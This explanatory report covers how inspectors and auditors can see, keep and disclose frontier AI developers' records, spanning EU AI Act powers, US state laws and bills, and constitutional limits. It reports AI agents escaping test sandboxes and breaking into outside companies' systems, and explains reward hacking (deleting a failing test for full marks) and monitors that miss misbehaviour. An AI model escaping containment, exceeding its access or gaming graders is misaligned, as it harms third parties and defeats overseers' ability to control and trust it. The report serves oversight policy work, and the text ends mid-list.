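# What Government Inspectors of Frontier AI Developers May See, Keep and Disclose

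## Who inspects frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law on frontier AI sets its own thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a smaller company may be covered by one law but not another.

Until recently, outsiders who checked frontier AI developers mostly tested their models. The developer gave testers access to a model, and they sent it questions and tasks and reported what it could do. In 2026, governments and private evaluators also began to ask how a company trains its models, how it monitors the ones its own staff use, and who can access its files. Answering these questions requires records that developers normally keep private, such as activity logs, training code, security plans and internal messages.

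### Inspectors, auditors and embedded assessors

An inspector is a government official, or an expert acting under a government's legal authority, who examines a developer. For example, a European Commission official who asks a company for its safety test results is an inspector.

An auditor is a private party that checks a developer against a standard stated before the work starts. The developer may hire the auditor voluntarily or because the law requires it. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the requirements on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

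Embedded assessors, whose brief is looser, are outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months under a contract with it. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models scheme against their developers, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months within OpenAI. Their right to be there comes from OpenAI's consent, whereas an inspector's may come from statute.

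An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. For example, a testing laboratory with a state licence to certify AI models would be an IVO.

Supervision is continuous oversight of a company by officials who may ask for non-public information without first suspecting a violation. Bank examiners work this way. Charnock and colleagues also list nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries where on-site examination is common. A lawsuit, by contrast, starts from a grievance. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

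### Government testing by consent

No US federal agency supervises frontier developers the way bank examiners supervise banks. The closest is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though its main role seemed to stay much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It got its present name in autumn 2026, when Trump had the executive branch replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

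CAISI tests only the models that developers choose to submit. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and in spring 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same before release. By then, The Next Web reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were never released to the public. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can check whether the models would help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. But a company can withdraw from its agreement at any time. It can also release a model in which it has found something dangerous without submitting it, and CAISI has no power to compel disclosure or stop the release.

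The centre is underfunded for the size of its task, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House pushed one out in April 2026 after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would stand in, and he was still doing so in November. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluation reports, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

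It is unclear who directs CAISSI's work. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier The Information, as relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, so the arrangement is unconfirmed. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more of the money and attention it needs.

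Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives this voluntary testing a more definite structure without making it compulsory. The order sets up classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". It also sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, while Commerce, CAISI's own department, is only among those they consult. The order also states that none of this may be read as authorising mandatory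 licensing.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how the framework works in detail. A White House official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the administration briefed companies on it and did not publish it. A coalition of advocates was still asking for its release on 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

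Europe has gone further on paper. The European Commission's AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which empowers it to demand information. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The UK's AI Security Institute is more like CAISSI, as a government testing body that relies on developers' cooperation, though its budget would be around $80 million a year by the Associated Press's comparison.

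### From models to companies

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test bypassed the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The weak points were the developers' containment and monitoring, which a tester who can only connect to a finished model cannot see. Such a tester might also have missed the behaviour itself, since OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup.

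Some evaluators had already begun to assess companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed several developers early in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific". In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The second followed the Hugging Face breach, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days.

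In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator.

The White House then collected a broader and weaker commitment. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" and that creates no legal duty. Each company undertakes four layers of control:

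- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they stay within bounds;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up.

The third layer, which matters most for inspection, lets the company choose its examiner. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. The signatories did accept that turning these steps into law might make sense over time.

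On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and all four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days to produce recommendations. That period began on 15 October, when the members adopted their charter, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027.

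It is unclear what the force will recommend. The White House said the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, however, Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk (2026) reported that the force was considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton's example was a set of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Michael is to build the system through which developers would report such incidents. A duty to report would give the government less access than a right to inspect, because the company writes the report.

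The latest step came on 16 November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, presents the agreements as part of OpenAI's commitments under the accord. Whether they also fulfil Altman's pledge is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil the pledge. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level".

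At the end of 2026, the outsiders who have the most access to American developers are private parties those developers invited, while the government's own testers mostly see models.

### Five questions about one log

Much of the argument over these arrangements turns on the word "access", which covers too much. A single record makes the difficulty plainer.

An AI agent working through a test task at a frontier developer might escape its sandbox (the closed environment it is meant to stay in) and reach another company's server. The developer's systems would log every command the agent issued, every address it contacted, the reasoning it wrote out between steps, and perhaps a password it picked up on the way. Such logs are part of a developer's telemetry, the records its systems produce automatically as they run, and are often the only good evidence of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher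 on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight can miss a huge mistake along the way, and has to read the steps to find it.

Permission to see one kind of record does not give an inspector access to another. The June order provides for access to models but does not mention logs, so an official could test a model for 30 days and never learn of the escape. Access can also be partial. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team could not query the model involved in the breach or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that there was so much material that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than its own. Permission to read a large log is therefore of little use without permission to run software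 on it.

Custody means physical or legal control of a copy. An inspector who reads the log on a company laptop in a company office has access but not custody. If she takes a copy back to a government machine, she can later check it against the company's version, but she also creates a second place from which someone might steal the password and the developer's methods. Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues suggest limits on what evaluators may take offsite.

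The period for which an inspector may keep a record can run from the end of the inspection, from the end of a court case, or from no specified event. Retention matters even when the inspector has taken no copy, since the developer may routinely delete its own log before she returns with a second question. Only a legal hold, a duty to preserve records for a proceeding, would suspend that deletion. The June order calls for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but not on retention. The framework that the agencies wrote under the order may cover it, but the coalition that wrote to Trump in September could not have known whether it did.

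If an inspector learns that a developer's AI agent reached another company's server, that company has an obvious claim to be told, and other developers that run similar agents have a reasonable one. Congress and the public may also want to know. In METR's early 2026 review of developers, the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the report. A government inspector might instead work under a statute that forbids or requires disclosure.

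The last question is what she may use the log for, since an agency can keep it secret and still act on it. Ferguson, for instance, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and also chairs the FTC, which has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. A company that reports the escape to Michael's new system will want to know whether Ferguson's commission may use the same log against it. The NSA decides which models the June order covers, and The Next Web reported in the spring that it was already using Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own. If the log contained a new way into a common kind of server, an intelligence agency could keep the technique confidential and use it. Only a use limit, a rule on the purposes for which information from an inspection may be used, would prevent that.

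## The legal power to demand information

An access right is a legal entitlement to see or obtain certain information from a developer. An inspector who wants the log of the escaped agent could use four kinds of access right, which differ mainly in who acts first and what happens if the developer refuses.

Under a voluntary agreement, such as CAISI's testing agreements, the developer gives access on terms it accepts and can usually withdraw. A developer that refuses risks bad press at most.

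A reporting duty requires the developer to send certain information at set times or after specified events. The inspector learns of the escape without asking, but she does not get the log.

An agency can demand the log itself in a specific investigation. But in practice it needs some reason to open one, and it may never learn of an escape that nobody reported.

Standing supervisory access removes that obstacle. An official may ask for this log, or any other, at any time, because the law places the company's line of business under supervision. No official in the United States or Europe yet has such access to frontier developers, though the EU's powers come closest.

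### Requests and evaluations in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Officials may start with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the developer, before using their formal power to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the documents that the Act already obliges developers to write, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they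 send.

The Commission could therefore request the agent's log if it could explain how the log bears on a duty under the Act. It would not need to suspect a violation first. But it would still depend on the developer to find the right records and send all of them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may itself evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may then request access to the model through an application programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. Customers' software uses an API to send questions to a model, so API access alone would show an inspector little more than a customer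 sees.

The Commission settled in July how much further its officials may go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to request:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

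The developer may not leave in place technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. For instance, it could not comply by offering a very slow connection, because the Commission may set minimum speeds.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could watch the tests, work out what officials suspect, and might train the model to pass. But the developer would then have no record of its own if it later accused an evaluator of copying something.

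Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission picks them, usually through an open call. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The four groups that made agreements with OpenAI in November may therefore find it harder to qualify, despite their experience.

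Article 101 of the Act provides for the fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer risks one if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and every request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

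These powers have two important gaps. Neither article mentions entering a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, which EU competition officials have long been able to do. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer might argue that this exemption covers an internal test of an unreleased model, even if the model attacked another company during the test. The Commission could answer that a developer that intends to sell a model must manage its risks throughout the model's life, and no court has ruled on the question.

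### The first European requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The later date may be that of the announcement, since Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, posted about the requests that weekend. She told Euractiv that this was the first use of the enforcement powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

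In its requests on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how the developers monitor them after release. The other requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, Mondaq reports. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its spokesman said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but gave no details.

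These requests seem to have been binding, though this is debatable. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. Under it, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. However, these requests were titled "Simple request for information", and under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, rather than models, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. The question would be settled only if the Commission fined a developer for not answering and won in court.

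### What American laws and bills offer

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed two bills that would go further. These laws and bills differ considerably in who may see what information.

| Law or bill | Who sees the information | What the developer provides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use of models; reports of critical safety incidents | Every three months; within 15 days of discovering an incident |
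| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor that the developer retains | Evidence of compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed IVO, and the Commerce Department through it | Unredacted records, personnel and systems | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
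| American AI Security Act (bill) | National Security Agency | The model; information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans | Before release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more |

California and New York mostly rely on what developers report. If an agent escaped at a company in California, the state might receive a description of the incident two weeks later, but SB 53 would not entitle an official to check it against the log. The state can demand more when it sues. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, its lawyers have a plaintiff's usual right to demand relevant documents, but only for that case.

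Illinois's audits go further, though the auditor, rather than the state, looks at the evidence. New York's chosen agency, the Department of Financial Services, also supervises banks. Its staff are used to examining companies and may want more than incident reports.

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a cosponsor. It would create an under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department and require two kinds of private examination. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The biggest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether those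 frameworks are good enough.

The auditor and the IVO would both have a right of access to records, systems and staff, but the developer could restrict the auditor more. It could forbid the auditor to take notes or copies and make her read everything on its premises. It could impose only "reasonable" security rules on the IVO, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

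The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not hold a bad report back. After that, the deadlines are short:

- The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations.
- The IVO has seven days from that reply to give its opinion on whether the plan is adequate.
- The developer must send Commerce a summary of the findings, including the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

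If new information overturns an earlier conclusion, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

An IVO could therefore read the escaped agent's log. The government's access is narrower and depends on what the IVO chose to examine. Commerce and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted assessment report and its "supporting materials", which would presumably include the log if the IVO had relied on it. If the IVO had never looked at the log, Commerce would have to order a special assessment, which the bill allows at any time.

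Under the bill, a developer that denies access to an IVO faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. In what looks like a drafting mistake, this penalty doesn't cover the provision that gives Commerce and the attorney general access to the unredacted materials, though the attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to comply. The access rules for the annual audit are also confusing, because one provision gives Commerce only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

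Under this kind of supervision, the first six-monthly report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to write rules for IVOs and would then have to license one. The developers would have up to a year after that to retain one.

The American AI Security Act would instead have government officials do the examining. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications, MeriTalk reports. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* calls this "full access". The agency would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and a developer would generally have to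 follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He may be right about clearances, since some of what officials know about weapons is classified. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. And because the review takes place before release, it would come too late for incidents like the breach of Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act's assessments, held every six months, would at least cover a developer's internal use of its models.

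Both bills lapse if this Congress does not pass them before the next one sits in January 2027. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* showed no recorded votes on that bill by late August. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking it and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The original would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would probably displace much of the three state laws. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of how developers use AI to build new AI. Her party will control both chambers, so future legislation will probably be closer to her version than to the original.

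The developers' own proposals offer evaluators broad access but weak legal backing, since the evaluators could not fine a company that refused them access. Amodei wants every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic plans to give those it hosts desks, badges and company laptops, New Jersey 101.5 reports. This is roughly the access that the European Commission may demand for a model, and it is better in one respect, because evaluators working in the office can overhear things that nobody wrote down.

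### The case for supervision

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for giving officials standing access to information in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI. He defines supervision as such access combined with discretion over what to do with the information. A supervisor might read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels, and might then offer informal advice, ask for changes or delay a product.

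The argument is that AI changes so quickly that detailed safety rules written now may soon be useless or get in the way of harmless work, whereas supervisors can adjust what they ask for as they learn. Agencies can also revise written rules, and the FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of its rules for safety frameworks. But officials who see only what a rule requires are badly placed to notice when it has stopped working.

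The argument's next and strongest premise is that developers know much more than the government, especially about unreleased models. The July breach, for example, started inside a company. A company given a fixed list of required documents also knows exactly what it has to get right, and may neglect everything else. That neglect becomes risky if officials can ask for anything relevant.

Wills then argues that information is of little use unless officials can act on it. This premise is more controversial, because one can accept broad access and still want strict limits on intervention. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. An IVO sees almost everything, but only the commerce secretary can suspend a model, and a final suspension requires written reasons that a court can review. Wills would presumably reply that small interventions matter too. A supervisor who can suggest a change early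 may never need to issue an emergency order later, and companies have a reason to be open with her if openness leads to lighter supervision.

The argument also relies on precedent. Governments already supervise banks, aviation and nuclear power, where companies often understand their technology better than officials do. These precedents show that supervision is feasible, but not that it prevents disasters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though examiners had found many of its problems, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the examiners had not acted forcefully enough. AI supervisors would also have less information to judge by, because there is no agreed number for a model's safety comparable to the capital ratio that banks must meet.

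Finally, inspectors would have few companies to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size at five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 people. At $200,000 a person, 100 staff would cost $20 million, which is an ordinary expense for a government but twice CAISSI's present budget.

If all this holds, Wills's proposal follows fairly naturally. The law would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Companies would begin by sending regular reports, and supervisors would ask for more information where something worried them.

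### Overreach, cost and capture

Wills acknowledges several drawbacks, including the risk that supervisors may overreach. An office set up to prevent catastrophes could drift into copyright, jobs or political speech, and an official with broad discretion can treat two similar companies differently without having to explain why. This is a serious worry when the president's staff may be directing the government's AI testers. A narrow statutory purpose and a duty to give written reasons for important demands would help, but both would make supervisors slower.

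The cost to companies is harder to estimate than the cost to the government. A supervisor's question might take an hour to answer or occupy a team of engineers for a week, and the engineers who can answer it are probably the ones who work on safety. Uncertainty adds to the cost, because a company may not know what its supervisor will accept until it asks. These costs would be easier to bear for the handful of companies that spend billions on AI than for a smaller one that has just crossed the threshold.

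Capture means that officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Some may go easy on a company that could later hire them at several times their salary. Others may come to see things as the company does after sharing an office with its staff for a year. AI developers pay so well that the risk is worse than in most industries. To reduce the risk of capture, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant, but an inspector who rotates out takes her knowledge of the plant with her.

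Wills thinks none of these problems is strong enough to defeat the case. That is plausible for access to information, since every other arrangement faces them too, and an auditor paid by the company is hardly safer from capture. It is less clear for the power to delay or change products, because a captured or politicised supervisor could do real damage by approving something dangerous or punishing a company the White House dislikes. Lawmakers could reasonably grant access first and add that power later.

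### Constitutional limits in the United States

Even if Congress adopted supervision, the Fourth Amendment would limit how officials could use it. The amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Courts are much more lenient about demands for records than about visits.

The leading case on records is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered a salt company to file reports showing how it was complying with an earlier order, and the company objected. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must fall within the agency's authority and not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. If Congress gave an agency authority over the safety of AI agents, a request for the log of one agent's escape would easily pass this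 test, but a request for every log that a developer has ever produced might not.

Visits are different because an inspector who is refused entry may need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who asked to look around the working area without a warrant, and the Court agreed with the owner. But the agency can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan. An AI inspector could thus obtain warrants under a regular schedule of two visits a year to each large developer.

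"Closely regulated" businesses, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors, are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that uncovered stolen vehicles, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit the time, place and scope of inspections well enough to substitute for a warrant.

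The Court has since kept the exception narrow. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) struck down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and arrest on the spot any hotel owner who refused. The Court held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they are penalised for refusing. It also rejected the argument that hotels are closely regulated. It had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards), and it saw nothing in running a hotel that poses a "clear and significant risk" to public welfare.

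It would be easier to show that a frontier developer poses a serious risk than that a hotel does. The FRONTIER Act concerns models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. The developer's lawyers would argue that the industry has been lightly regulated. California's law took effect only in January 2026, most of the state rules concern reports and audits, and the federal government requires no licence. A gun dealer, by contrast, needs a federal licence and must keep records of every sale.

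New rules would not necessarily prevent AI development from counting as a closely regulated industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court observed that if only the length of regulation mattered, new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never qualify. That reasoning fits AI well. A frontier developer is probably not a closely regulated business today, but it might become one if Congress passed a detailed scheme with licences, regular inspections and clear limits on inspectors. A statute that merely called the industry closely regulated would not be enough.

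Inspectors can get most of what they need without the exception. They can demand the logs and give the developer time to object, or visit with a warrant. The exception would mainly help with surprise visits, where the fear is that someone will destroy evidence. *Patel* suggests an alternative even for those visits, since an officer who suspects that a hotel owner will tamper with the register may guard it until the hearing. For a digital log, an immediate legal hold might serve the same purpose, but only if the developer obeyed it.

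Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refuses an IVO could argue its case when the attorney general sues, which is better than being arrested on the spot, as a hotelkeeper might be for refusing an inspection. But a penalty of up to $1 million a day could accrue until the court decides, and a judge might think that this pressures companies into giving up a valid objection. Congress could fix the problem by pausing the penalty while a court considers a prompt challenge.

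The Fourth Amendment probably applies to IVOs, even though they are private bodies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests by private railway companies because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results. An IVO that works under a government licence, and that a developer must admit by law, seems to act for the government at least as much as those companies did. An embedded assessor whom a developer freely invites in would not raise the issue, because the developer has consented.

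## Models, training records and telemetry

An inspector who can demand records still has to know which ones to ask for. A frontier developer keeps many saved versions of each model and more logs than anyone could read, and most are irrelevant to any particular question. It is therefore easier to start from what the inspector wants to find out.

The table takes four questions that the incidents of 2026 raised.

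| Question | Records needed | What they can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the released model the one tested? | Checkpoints of both models; the instructions, tools and filters used with each; a history of changes | Whether the model and its set-up are the same | Whether a difference affects safety, unless someone repeats the tests |
| Did training reward deception? | Training tasks and data; reward records; samples of the model's attempts; checkpoints from before and after | Whether deceptive attempts earned high scores | Whether those scores caused what the model did later |
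| What did agents do during internal use? | A list of every agent run; action logs; reasoning transcripts; network records | Which commands agents issued and which systems they reached | Actions that nobody logged; an agent's motives, with any certainty |
| Did monitoring catch it? | Alerts and their times; what staff did about each; samples of activity that raised no alert | How quickly staff responded; roughly how much the monitor missed | Whether the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour |

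### The tested model and the released one

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in its training. An inspector can compare the version that testers examined with the version that customers use by computing a hash of each version's file. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. If the two hashes match, the weights are almost certainly identical.

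A mismatch is harder to interpret. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but may barely affect behaviour. They may also have trained the model for another week after the tests. The history of changes would help the inspector tell these cases apart.

The inspector also needs to know how the model is set up, since the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions, tools and filters, as OpenAI's agents did between its internal tests and the production ChatGPT setup. If the developer chooses which file she hashes, she has to trust that the same file is running on its servers.

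Even a careful match soon goes out of date. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator assessed, and that a new version needs a new review. Repeated reviews would be demanding for a developer that updates its models often, so inspectors would probably need a rule for which changes are too small to require one.

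### What training rewarded

Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The stored scores are called reward records.

The scores alone would not reveal deception. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and instead deletes the test that the program keeps failing. If the grader only counts failed tests, the model gets full marks, and the reward record looks the same as for an honest repair. The inspector needs to see the attempt and have it regraded. With a few thousand regraded attempts, she can estimate how often cheating was rewarded. She can then compare checkpoints from before and after the training to see whether the model cheats more.

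It is much harder to prove that those rewards caused a later incident. The model might have learned the same habit from other tasks, or from the text used at the start of its training. The best test would be to train a second model without the suspect tasks, which is expensive for a frontier model. METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour traces to specific training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

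### What agents did, and whether anyone noticed

Tests before release can miss failures that appear when staff use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model it had trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not caught, and it paused access.

Action logs show what an agent did. Its reasoning transcripts, or chains of thought, are often the best evidence of why it did it, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it. An inspector should therefore treat a transcript as useful evidence that may be incomplete or misleading.

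She also needs a list of every agent run, because otherwise she cannot tell whether she has all the logs. Network records can serve as a check if the developer keeps them on a separate system that the agents cannot reach. If those records include a connection to an outside server that appears in no agent's log, a log or part of one is missing.

Alerts are warnings that a monitoring system raises about an agent's behaviour. They cover only what the monitor caught, so an inspector who wants to know what it missed has to read some of the activity that raised no alert. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 40 runs in a month and raises no alert on 100,000 others. If the inspector reads a random sample of 1,000 of those others and finds two cases of misbehaviour, her best estimate is that the monitor missed 200 cases and caught one in six. But because she found only two, the true number missed could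 plausibly be anywhere between about 25 and 700.

Another way to check a monitor is to attack it, as a METR staff member did at Anthropic in March. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover how internal agents are monitored, what permissions they have, and how well the models are aligned.

### How much to take on trust

Nearly all of these records come from the developer, so an inspector has to decide how far to rely on them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions:

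- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information that the company provides and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system.
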